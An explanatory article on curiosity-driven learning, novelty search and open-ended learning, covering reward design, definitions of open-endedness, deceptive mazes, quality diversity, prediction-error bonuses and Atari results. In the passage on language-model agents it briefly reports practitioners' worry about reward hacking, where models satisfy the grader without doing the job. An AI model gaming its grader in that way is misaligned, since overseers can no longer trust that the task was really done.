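# Curiosity, novelty search and open-ended learning as alternatives to designer-specified tasks

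## What it means for a designer to specify the task

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that acts and learns from what follows. Curiosity-driven learning, novelty search and open-ended learning are families of methods that aim to have an agent find worthwhile things to do without a person listing them first. Most agents instead learn from a *designer-specified task*, in which people write down a setting and a standard of success before learning begins, and the agent improves against that standard. Specifying even a small task takes a surprising amount of writing.

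### A robot that collects cans

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One example is a battery-powered office robot that collects empty drink cans. At each step, its program registers the battery as high or low and chooses one of three actions: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or return to the charger. The program then receives a reward that depends on what happens next: +1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to carry the robot back, and 0 for most other steps. It estimates how much reward, both immediate and later, tends to follow each action in each situation, and gradually comes to favor the actions with higher estimates. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on the situation.

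Nothing in the learning method refers to litter or to the annoyance of rescuing robots. Only the −3 reflects how bad the designer thinks a rescue is, and changing it can change which policy the robot learns. Suppose a successful search step brings in two cans on average, and every search has an even chance of taking the battery down a level. A robot that recharges whenever the battery is low collects four cans in an average cycle of three steps, or 1.33 per step. A robot that searches until the battery dies collects six cans in an average cycle of four steps but needs one rescue. With a penalty of 3, its average reward is 0.75 per step, so learning favours recharging. Without a penalty, the average is 1.5, so learning favours searching until the battery dies. The two policies do equally well when the penalty is two-thirds of a can.

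A reward that a designer attaches to chosen outcomes in this way is an *extrinsic reward*. The designer also made less visible choices, deciding that two battery levels were enough and that the robot could not ask people to use the bin.

Language models trained to act as agents also depend on people to specify their tasks. OpenEnv is a software interface for packaging training environments. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the people who write an environment define both how the task behaves and what feedback the agent gets. Even the wording of a task can matter. In a calendar-scheduling environment by the company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar identifiers and about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary words. People in the field told the research group Epoch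 AI that the number of human task builders is growing and that quality is hard to maintain at that scale. Their most consistent worry was reward hacking, in which models find ways to satisfy the grader without doing the job.

### The bitter lesson, and how far it reaches

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search and self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and general methods prevailed similarly in computer vision. Sutton argues that in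 each field built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researcher, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. He wants "agents that can discover like we can", without our discoveries built in.

All of these cases concern how to solve a problem that people had already specified. In chess, the goal was checkmate, and in speech recognition, it was to identify the words the speaker had said. The lesson therefore doesn't settle whether people must always supply tasks and rewards, or whether these are one more piece of built-in knowledge that computation will eventually replace.

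There is a fair case for replacing designer-specified tasks, because a hand-written list of tasks, like a hand-written theory of chess, is limited to what people think of. But search was able to overtake human chess knowledge because the rules of chess make it easy to determine who won every game. There is no comparable test for whether a task was worth learning, and it isn't obvious that one could exist without depending on somebody's taste.

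In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose reducing the human role in specifying the task, but not removing it. They object to rewards from a human rater who judges an action before seeing its consequences, because an agent then cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They would instead take rewards from measurable events in the world. In their example, a person still provides a broad goal and some feedback. A user asks for help with getting fit, a neural network turns that request into a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's later satisfaction is used to correct the function.

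In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria for that evaluation come from the agent. Reinforcement learning provides self-evaluation, because the agent learns from reward how well a whole course of action went, but the criteria come from outside, through the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton credit research on internal rewards with reducing this dependence on outside criteria, but they judge that full autonomy "remains unrealized".

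### Three different ambitions

Attempts to do without a designer-specified task may reward exploration inside a given world, let the agent choose its goals, or let an algorithm create the worlds.

Rewarding exploration is the most modest alternative to a designer-specified task. The can robot might receive a bonus whenever its camera shows something it failed to predict. This is a form of *intrinsic motivation*, a reward computed from the agent's own experience, such as surprise or control, rather than from success at a given task. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, class such bonuses as knowledge-based, because they compare what happens with what the agent already knows. Knowledge-based rewards include those for prediction error, novelty and learning progress (the rate at which errors fall). Engineers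 often add them where extrinsic rewards are rare, to keep the agent exploring until it finds one, and the designer's task then stays the same.

Colas and Karch's survey defines a goal as a compact representation of what the agent is after, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary multi-goal learning, engineers write both in advance. An *autotelic* agent, from the Greek for self and end, has to generate its own goals and work out for itself whether it has reached them. If the can robot set itself the goal of putting three cans in a row by the window, for example, it would need some way to detect that they were there. An agent can only set goals that its representation can express. If the robot represents goals as lists of can positions, it cannot set a goal about noise, however much it learns. Existing systems represent goals as target coordinates, images or sentences,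 and each format can express goals that another cannot.

Designers also have to create the worlds in which an agent trains. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) argue in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that building a good range of these by hand is slow and error-prone. In their scheme, developers supply an environment with some parameters left open, and an algorithm fills them in. For the can robot, these might be the number of rooms and the distance to the charger. Random settings do not adapt to what the agent can already do, and an adversary that only tries to make the agent fail tends to build impossible levels. Dennis and colleagues therefore train two agents and reward the level-builder for the gap between their scores, so it gets no reward for an impossible level, where both agents fail.

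That method automates the design of the worlds but not the reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) formally defines such an environment by adding free parameters to the usual ingredients of reinforcement learning, which include a reward function. A program could lay out a million offices for a robot that gets +1 per can in each. Conversely, a robot could invent its own goals in a single office that a person designed.

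### Open-endedness and its observer

This leaves open what would count as success without a task. The usual answer is *open-endedness*, a system's capacity to keep producing things that are new to an observer and learnable by that observer. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) introduced the idea to general readers, with natural evolution as the precedent. The most precise version is in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

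They consider a system that produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer who has seen everything up to time t uses a statistical model to predict the artefact at some later time T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how badly that prediction turns out. A system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions on the expected loss E:

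- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, something less predictable always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every T, and every t and t′ with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history always makes the same future artefact easier to predict.

Novelty and learnability each rule out cases that the other would allow. A television showing static is learnable, because an observer gradually works out that every pattern is equally likely, but after that no frame is less predictable than another, so the static stops being novel. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels is novel at every switch but not learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer's abilities.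 Hughes and colleagues give the example of a series of new aircraft designs. A mouse finds the designs novel but learns nothing from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them but finds nothing new. The series is open-ended only for an engineering student, who finds the designs novel and can learn from them.

Hughes and colleagues use the loss to capture what is interesting, and the word "interesting" does not appear in the definition. For them, the interesting parts of an artefact are the features that the observer has decided are useful to learn about. For example, a research student reading a rival laboratory's papers tries to predict the methods and ignores the font. The student's loss has to reflect that preference before the student starts predicting.

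A toy case shows how much depends on this choice. Every minute, the can robot rolls one metre east or west on the toss of a coin, and each artefact consists of its position and the direction of its last move. One observer scores predictions by squared error in position. The best guess at time t for the robot's position at time T is its position at time t, and the expected squared error is T − t. This error grows as T increases and shrinks as t approaches T, so both conditions hold and the robot's aimless rolling is open-ended. Another observer scores only whether the prediction got the direction right. The expected loss is then always one half, so neither condition holds and the same rolling is not open-ended.

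Hughes and colleagues accept that open-endedness depends on the observer, and call the choice of observer a "free parameter". For AI research they give priority to human observers, because the purpose is to make things of value to people. They require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system, so that nobody can choose a loss that gives the verdict they want. They have two replies to the worry that the definition is merely subjective. First, open-endedness becomes measurable once the observer is fixed, for instance by testing how well people predict the system. Second, all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions converge on an ideal method of inference. The first reply seems right, but the second is weaker, because the two observers of the rolling robot both predict perfectly well, and an ideal method of inference determines only how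 an observer should predict, not which features deserve predicting.

Stanley and colleagues had made a similar point using the example of a bicycle. Gears for climbing look like an innovation only if the world has hills and people who care about getting up them.

The rolling robot also illustrates a concern in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026), that a system can remain novel and learnable forever while the agent gets no better at anything. The paper instead measures how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. It counts an environment as open-ended if some agent can keep that quantity growing at a steady rate. Information that doesn't help the agent choose is excluded. For example, a slot machine with ten arms, each with a fixed payout that is an arbitrary real number, is not open-ended.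 A single pull reveals infinitely many digits, but picking the best arm never takes more than about 3.3 bits.

As a positive example, Zhu and Van Roy construct something like an endless row of switches. Each has a hidden value, and the values average −1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. Getting more reward always requires finding out about more switches. This approach captures improvement, which the conditions on prediction loss miss, but it starts from a reward function, which Zhu and Van Roy wrote in this example. The reward now determines what matters, rather than the observer's loss.

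### Six places where people's choices enter

Standards often move like this, so it helps to have a fixed list of places to look. There are six *points of human input*, and a method that removes people from one may depend more on them at another.

The designer's choice of *world* determines what can happen. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that they could learn from. Hughes and colleagues attribute this largely to people having invented the game. When an algorithm generates the worlds, the designer instead chooses the *environment encoding*, which is the set of parameters or the programming language used to build them. For example, an office generator can't produce a staircase if it has no parameter for stairs.

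The *description* determines which differences count. If the can robot's log records only where it is at the end of the day, a day spent collecting forty cans and a day spent idle at the charger may count as the same behaviour. Any measure of novelty has to work from some such log.

The *score* sets the value of each outcome, like the −3 for a rescue. An intrinsic reward is also a score, since somebody chose to reward surprise rather than, say, control.

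The *filter* determines what is admitted. A program that draws office plans might discard every plan with no route to the charger. This rule excludes whole regions of possible plans without ranking any of them.

*Data* supplies human text, pictures or choices, often in bulk. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians. It then generated about a hundred million more through its own practice. Language models use far more human data, and Hughes and colleagues consider it an advantage that these models have absorbed human notions of what is interesting from human writing.

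The last step is the *final judgement* of whether the system worked. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced a set of statistics for measuring how open-ended an artificial world is, and Alastair Channon's simulated world Geb later passed the test at its highest grade. Stanley and colleagues saw Geb's success as a reason to doubt the test, because anyone watching could see creatures learning to chase each other and little else that was exciting.

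## Novelty search in a deceptive maze

The people who built Geb and similar simulated worlds hoped that creatures competing to survive would keep producing new forms. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed *novelty search*, which rewards new behaviour directly, without a simulated ecosystem. They also had an engineering reason for the method, which was that rewarding an algorithm for progress towards a goal can cause it to fail.

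### How a goal can mislead

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, such as neural networks that steer a robot. It scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. The score, called *fitness*, usually measures how close a design came to doing what the engineers want. For a robot in a maze, an obvious measure is how near it is to the goal when time runs out.

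Suppose only a wall separates a dead end from the goal. Robots that drive into the dead end finish close to the goal, so they score well and their offspring fill the next generation. The real route first leads away from the goal, so a robot that starts along it scores worse than those in the dead end, and the algorithm discards it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this *deception* in *Abandoning Objectives* and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart fails and you have to push them together first.

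Engineers already tried to get around misleading scores, some by keeping the population varied and others by rewarding a series of easier tasks that led up to the hard one. Lehman and Stanley object that a misleading score still guides the search when the population is varied, and that anyone who can lay out the intermediate tasks must already know a good deal about how to solve the hard one.

### The algorithm

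Novelty search changes only the score. In the maze it works as follows:

1. The program creates a population of small random neural networks and an empty *archive*, the store of earlier behaviours.
2. Each network drives a robot for a fixed time, and the program records a *behaviour description*. In the main maze experiments this is just the robot's final x and y position.
3. The program compares each description with the rest of the population and the archive, and computes a novelty score.
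4. Any robot whose novelty exceeds a threshold goes into the archive.
5. The most novel robots become parents, the program mutates their networks, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the robot, past or present, whose description is closest to that of x, μ₂ is the next closest, and so on. The experimenter picks k. A robot gets a high score for stopping where few others have stopped, whether or not the place is near the goal.

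Novelty search ignores the goal when deciding which robots reproduce, but the experiment still uses it. The program stops when a robot finishes within five units of the goal, and the robots have sensors that indicate the goal's direction.

### What happened in the maze

Lehman and Stanley ran three versions of NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. One version selected for closeness to the goal, one for novelty, and one at random. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

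| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the goal-directed version needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Both methods' scores used only the robot's final position, so novelty search's advantage didn't come from having more information.

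However, novelty search won on a maze that its inventors, Lehman and Stanley, had designed to be deceptive. The result shows that ignoring the goal can be the better way to reach it, but not how often this happens. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing an objective.

The row with the missing walls best shows what designers still supply. With the walls in place, a robot soon runs out of new places to stop unless it learns to steer round obstacles. With two outer walls gone, it can drive out into empty space, where each slightly different heading gives a new end point. The novelty score keeps rewarding these robots although they learn nothing about the maze. The designer of the walled maze had therefore been guiding the search, by building a place where robots had to learn to steer in order to keep reaching new places. Goal-directed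 search didn't do significantly better or worse with the walls missing, since the difference between five and two successes in a hundred isn't statistically significant.

In a second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Novelty search compared robots by the position of their centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, its walkers averaged 4.04 metres, against 2.88 for selection by distance, and its best walker covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8. Early robots all fall over. Selection by distance favours those that fall furthest forward, while selection by novelty favours new ways of falling until these become scarce. After that, a robot has to stay up for a while to do anything new, because gravity and its body limit its behaviour as the walls did in the maze.

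### Putting the score back: quality diversity

Novelty search has no mechanism for improving a solution once it finds one. Lehman and Stanley suggested refining its discoveries with an ordinary optimiser, or rewarding novelty and fitness together. Pure novelty search and combined rewards both remain in use. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats them as two separate kinds of problem, with the combined reward being a weighted sum of novelty and performance.

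The most influential successors are *quality-diversity* algorithms, which look for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* names two main ones, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search with Local Competition. MAP-Elites divides the space of descriptions into a grid, keeps the best design found so far in each cell, and picks parents evenly from these designs. Novelty Search with Local Competition has no grid and ranks designs by both how empty their neighbourhood is and how well they perform.

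For a legged robot, the description might be how often each foot touches the ground. A hopping gait then competes only with other hopping gaits, so it can survive even if it is slower than a walking gait. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) points out that such a collection is also useful when conditions change, because if one gait fails, another may still work. But the designer has to write both a score and a description.

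### Which robot is the most novel?

The choice of behaviour description can reverse the result even with three robots. Robot A walks 40 units and ends at (0, 0), robot B walks 40 and ends at (10, 0), and robot C walks 10 and ends at (10, 1). The archive is empty and k = 1, so novelty is the distance to the nearest neighbour.

| Description | A | B | C | Most novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End point | 10 | 1 | 1 | A |
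| Distance walked | 0 | 0 | 30 | C |

A is the most novel by end point, where B and C are nearly identical, but C is the most novel by distance walked, where A and B are identical. If the description includes both, the result depends on the units. When x, y and the distance walked are in the same units, C is the most novel, with a score of about 30 against 10 for A and B. When the distance walked is in hundreds of units, A is the most novel again, because the walks then differ by only 0.3. Someone therefore has to decide how much distance walked should count the same as one unit of position.

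Lehman and Stanley tested several ways of describing a robot's behavior on the hard maze. Recording its position 200 times along the way, which yields 400 numbers, did no significant harm. Most attempts to record the end point less precisely, by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, also did no significant harm. Even with a grid of four squares, the search usually succeeded. But when the description was the robot's fitness, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Robots at equal distances from the goal then counted as identical even if they had stopped in opposite corners, so the search could treat a robot on the right path as a copy of one in a dead end.

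Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argued that a good description should generally merge designs whose descendants have similar chances of success and separate designs whose descendants don't. They tested this on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where a point starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner through mutations. Cells that mirror each other across the line from start to goal have the same prospects, and giving each such pair a single description cut the average number of trials from 63,440 to 27,427. Folding the grid along the other diagonal produces a space of the same size but gives the start and goal the same description, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded that way.

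In mazes, the right choice was harder to guess. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared recording only a robot's end point with recording eight positions along its path. The end point alone worked better in the medium maze, about equally well in the hard maze, and much worse in a new star-shaped maze. They suspect the narrow corridors are responsible, since many robots got stuck in them and quite different paths ended at nearly the same spot, but they call the result puzzling.

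To choose a description with confidence, a designer would need to know which designs have promising descendants, and that may be as hard as solving the original problem. Kistemaker and Whiteson call it an "irony" that a method meant to work independently of fitness relies on knowledge so closely tied to fitness. But they add that the designer must know only which features matter, not how they matter. Someone can guess that position is important in a maze without knowing which positions lead to the exit.

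### Even coverage, but of what?

In *Novelty search*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) use a simple model to argue that, in the long run, the algorithm comes to behave like uniform random sampling of the space of behaviors. This is useful because an engineer can't sample that space directly. Nobody knows which network weights will make a robot stop at a chosen point, and drawing weights at random typically produces many robots that do much the same thing.

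Whether coverage is uniform depends on how behaviour is described, though. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give the example of describing a maze robot by the direction it faces at the end. Robots could cover every direction by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

Coverage that is uniform under one description can be uneven under another, even when both carry the same information. A robot's position in an open circular field with a radius of 100 metres can be recorded as x and y coordinates, or as distance and compass bearing from the centre. Uniform coverage in x and y puts 19 times as many robots in the outermost ten metres as in the innermost ten, because the outer ring has 19 times the area. Uniform coverage in distance and bearing puts equal numbers in each.

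Doncieux and colleagues also asked what happens after the population has spread everywhere it can reach. Purely as a measurement, they bred thousands of extra offspring from individual robots and counted how many regions of the behaviour space these reached. The offspring remained widely spread long after the population had stopped expanding. They attribute this to the novelty score, which changes as regions fill up and so keeps favouring lineages that can move around easily. An engineer could use such a population when the task changes.

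This movement can continue without further discovery. In a maze that the robots have already covered, novelty search still rewards them for stopping a few millimetres from where others stopped. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find this underwhelming, and they leave the gap between complex and interesting behaviour to later research. One way to close that gap is to have people do the selecting, as on the picture-breeding website Picbreeder.

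### Can any measure of difference be neutral?

A short argument in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) implies that a designer can't escape the problem by counting every respect in which two behaviours differ. Suppose any group of things counts as a property, and having the property just means belonging to the group. If the world contains only robots A, B and C, there are seven groups: three with one member, three with two, and one with all three. A and B belong together to exactly two groups, the pair {A, B} and the whole trio, and the same is true of the other two pairs. Among n things, every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so no pair is more alike than any other.

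The physicist Satosi Watanabe had reached the same conclusion in 1969 with his *ugly duckling theorem*. If we count every property that logic can construct from a set of basic ones, a duckling has as much in common with a swan as one swan has with another. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) groups the result with another of Goodman's puzzles as examples of relativity that comes from logic and language. To judge some things more alike than others, we have to treat some properties as more important, and counting properties gives us no grounds for doing so.

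Some philosophers restrict similarity to natural properties, which include real features of the world such as position and distance but exclude arbitrary labels such as "being either A or C". This blocks the count, but it doesn't settle which of the three robots is the most novel. End point and distance walked are both natural properties, and the answer depends on which one is used.

Goodman's point about importance also still holds despite the objection. At an airport check-in desk, a pilot cares about the weight of the bags, while a passenger cares about where they are going and who owns them, so which bags are most alike depends on who is asking. An engineer's purpose can likewise make one description better than another. The argument is consistent with this, but it implies that the purpose has to come from somewhere.

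### Learning the description from data

Perhaps the purpose needn't come from a person writing down measurements. AURORA, the method in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), learns its descriptors from a robot's raw sensor readings. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) explains that AURORA alternates between searching for new behaviours and training a network to compress the recorded sensor data into a few numbers. After each round of training, it recalculates the description of everything in its archive.

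Designers often don't need to pick the measurements themselves. AURORA found varied and capable behaviours in a maze, on a six-legged robot and at air hockey without hand-written descriptions. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that performance dropped very little when AURORA's description replaced a hand-written one, and that combining AURORA with a stronger optimiser sometimes improved the robots' ability to adapt.

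Designers still pick the sensors and what the compression should preserve. A network trained to reconstruct camera images will tend to record whatever changes many pixels, which could be a flickering lamp. The relevance-guided method addresses this sort of problem by steering the learned description towards behaviours that help with a given task. The description becomes more useful because it again reflects a designer's purpose.

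Hedayatian and Nikolaidis estimate how often each policy takes each action in each situation, giving more weight to earlier steps. If the agent can observe its situation fully, these frequencies determine the policy completely. Their program, AutoQD, measures the distance between two sets of frequencies, compresses the result to a few dimensions, and uses those dimensions to describe policies in a quality-diversity search.

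Even with a complete record, AutoQD's distance between two behaviours depends on a width σ, which sets how close two situations must be to count as similar. If A, B and C stand still at their end points and the record contains only position, the distance between two robots standing d units apart is √(2 − 2e^(−d²/2σ²)). With σ = 10, B and C are about 0.10 apart and A is about 0.89 from B, so A stands out. With σ = 0.1, every pair is about 1.41 apart, so no robot is more novel than another.

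Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that their shortcut for computing this distance is accurate, but the proof assumes a given σ. Their compression also gives more weight to high-scoring policies, so the task's reward affects which differences the search can detect.

For language models, the learned description usually comes from an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *CoT-Evo* (2025) applies the nearest-neighbour formula to embeddings of a model's written reasoning. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) rewards novel reasoning during training and tests how much the choice of embedding matters. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts was 43.2% with one company's embedding model, 39.7% with another's, and 27.0% without any novelty reward. The two embeddings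 tied on an easier set of problems.

That is good evidence that reasonable descriptions can be interchangeable for a given purpose, but not that they are neutral. Both embedding models learned from large amounts of human writing, so they may agree because both picked up people's sense of which texts are alike.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) openly relies on that sense. Its program generates tasks for language models, finds the three most similar tasks in its archive by embedding, and uses another language model to judge whether the new one is different enough to keep. This filter is meant to reject trivial variants, such as a mathematics problem with the numbers changed, but it would also reject a physics problem that applies a familiar principle in a new setting. A physics teacher might well set that problem as well as the original, because students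 have to learn to recognise the principle in unfamiliar settings.

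## Curiosity-driven agents that play without a score

Curiosity-driven agents earn a reward at every step, and the reward is larger the worse they predicted what they would observe. Novelty search compares a behaviour with an archive only after the behaviour ends. The curiosity reward seems to require neither an archive nor a hand-written behaviour description.

### Prediction error as a reward

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a curiosity reward in 1991. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits him with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity. The agent has a model that predicts the results of its actions, and it gets more reward where the model is wrong. The model improves with experience, so the agent stops getting rewarded in places it visits often and does better by going somewhere else.

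Predicting a camera image is much harder than predicting a few sensor readings. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie (2015) used a deep neural network as the predictor, so that prediction error could serve as a bonus in Atari games, where the agent sees only the screen. The error was calculated from a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels.

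Suppose the can-collecting robot can see a tree through the office window. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. A falling can changes 40 pixels by 0.5, and a swaying branch changes 1,000 pixels by 0.5. If the robot predicted neither, the can adds 10 to the squared error and the branch adds 250. With practice the robot could learn how cans fall, but it can't learn the breeze, so it would go on earning a reward for watching the tree. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use moving leaves to make this point, and they measure the error in *features*, a short list of numbers computed from the image:

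r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here sₜ₊₁ is the next observation, φ(sₜ₊₁) is its list of features, and φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the list the agent predicted from the current features and its action. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and η scales the reward.

If φ records cans but not branches, the agent no longer earns a reward for watching the tree. Pathak and colleagues want features that cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as another driver's car, but leave out the leaves. They train a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and use the features the network learns instead of writing them by hand. Leaves don't help identify the action, so the training doesn't reward the network for recording them.

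"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" (2017) tested its method in a nine-room map built from the shooting game Doom, where the only extrinsic reward was for finding a vest. Starting from the farthest room, about 350 steps away by the best route, the curious agent that predicted learned features found the vest in 66% of runs. An agent without curiosity and one that predicted pixels never found it. In Super Mario Bros., with curiosity as the only reward, the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early kept it from seeing anything new. It got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross. It never saw the far side, so it had no prediction errors from there to learn from.

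### Fifty-four environments without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the end-of-game signal from the agents, because it reveals part of the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, rewarding an agent for every moment it stays alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, death returns the agent to the opening scene, which it already predicts well, so dying earns little curiosity reward.

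The researchers used game scores only to evaluate the agents afterwards. Agents that learned features with Pathak's method scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In some games they did about as well as agents trained on the score. In a larger training run, an agent reached 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other kept up longer and longer rallies until the emulator broke down.

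Random play is a weak baseline, though, and the curious agents failed to beat it in a quarter of the Atari games. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they could do worse than random play.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matches the score because game designers are good at leading players through a game. In Breakout, each hit removes a brick and leaves a less familiar pattern, so an agent that seeks unfamiliar patterns also collects points. If they are right, human judgement still guided the agent through the game's design, though not through the reward, much as the outer walls of Lehman and Stanley's maze guided novelty search. A simulated ant robot in the same study had less guidance from its environment. It learned something like walking, but nothing made the direction of its racetrack more interesting than any other, so distance along the track was a poor measure of what it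 had learned.

The study also compared ways of computing features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. An untrained network with random weights did surprisingly well, beating random play in 70% of the Atari games, perhaps because its features never changed and were easier to predict. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) cites the study as showing that features learned by predicting the agent's actions are the best current option. But they beat random features in only 55% of the Atari games, which is weak evidence for that claim. The Super Mario Bros. results support it better, since the learned features carried over to a level with a different colour scheme and the random ones didn't. Burda and colleagues warn, however, that the learned features may omit important things the agent can't immediately affect.

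### Random networks and Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and the player has to get past deadly obstacles to reach them. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a bonus that doesn't involve predicting the future at all:

1. The program creates a *target* network with random weights, which never change.
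2. The target network turns each observation into a list of numbers.
3. A second network, the *predictor*, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers.
4. The bonus is the squared difference between the two lists.

The predictor becomes accurate on scenes like those the agent has already seen, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar scene. The researchers trained agents on the game's score plus this bonus, and compared them with agents given a bonus for failing to predict the next observation and agents given no bonus. The table gives the average scores at the end of training.

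| Game | Random network distillation | Next-observation error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even agents trained on the bonus instead of the score consistently found more than half. Once an agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it tended to jump back and forth over a moving skull, possibly because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. The agent seldom finished the level, which requires saving two of the four keys for the last two doors. Opening nearer doors earns points immediately, and the bonus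 for saving keys was too small to outweigh that.

Papers on exploration bonuses had used different learning algorithms and lengths of training, which made it hard to tell what the bonuses contributed. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses using the same algorithm and 200 million frames of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, an older count-based bonus, which used estimated visit counts, did as well as the newer ones. On five of six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did no better than occasionally choosing a random action. On easier games, the count-based bonus usually lowered the score, while random network distillation and Pathak's method only matched random exploration.

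The study by Ali Taïga and colleagues is good evidence that some of the gains credited to exploration bonuses came from better learning algorithms. It isn't a full test of random network distillation, because the researchers left out other techniques that had contributed to that method's results, and most of the original experiments used nearly ten times as many frames.

*Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) compared methods on 49 Atari games. It cites a 2020 study by Ali Taïga's group as finding that popular exploration bonuses do worse than NoisyNet, which adds random noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus. The 2021 paper's own bonus, which reflects uncertainty about future reward, did better than the other bonuses tested under the same training scheme, so the poor results don't rule out every bonus.

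### The noisy television and learning progress

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can earn reward forever by watching television static, even though static isn't open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*. It affects any agent rewarded for errors it can't reduce.

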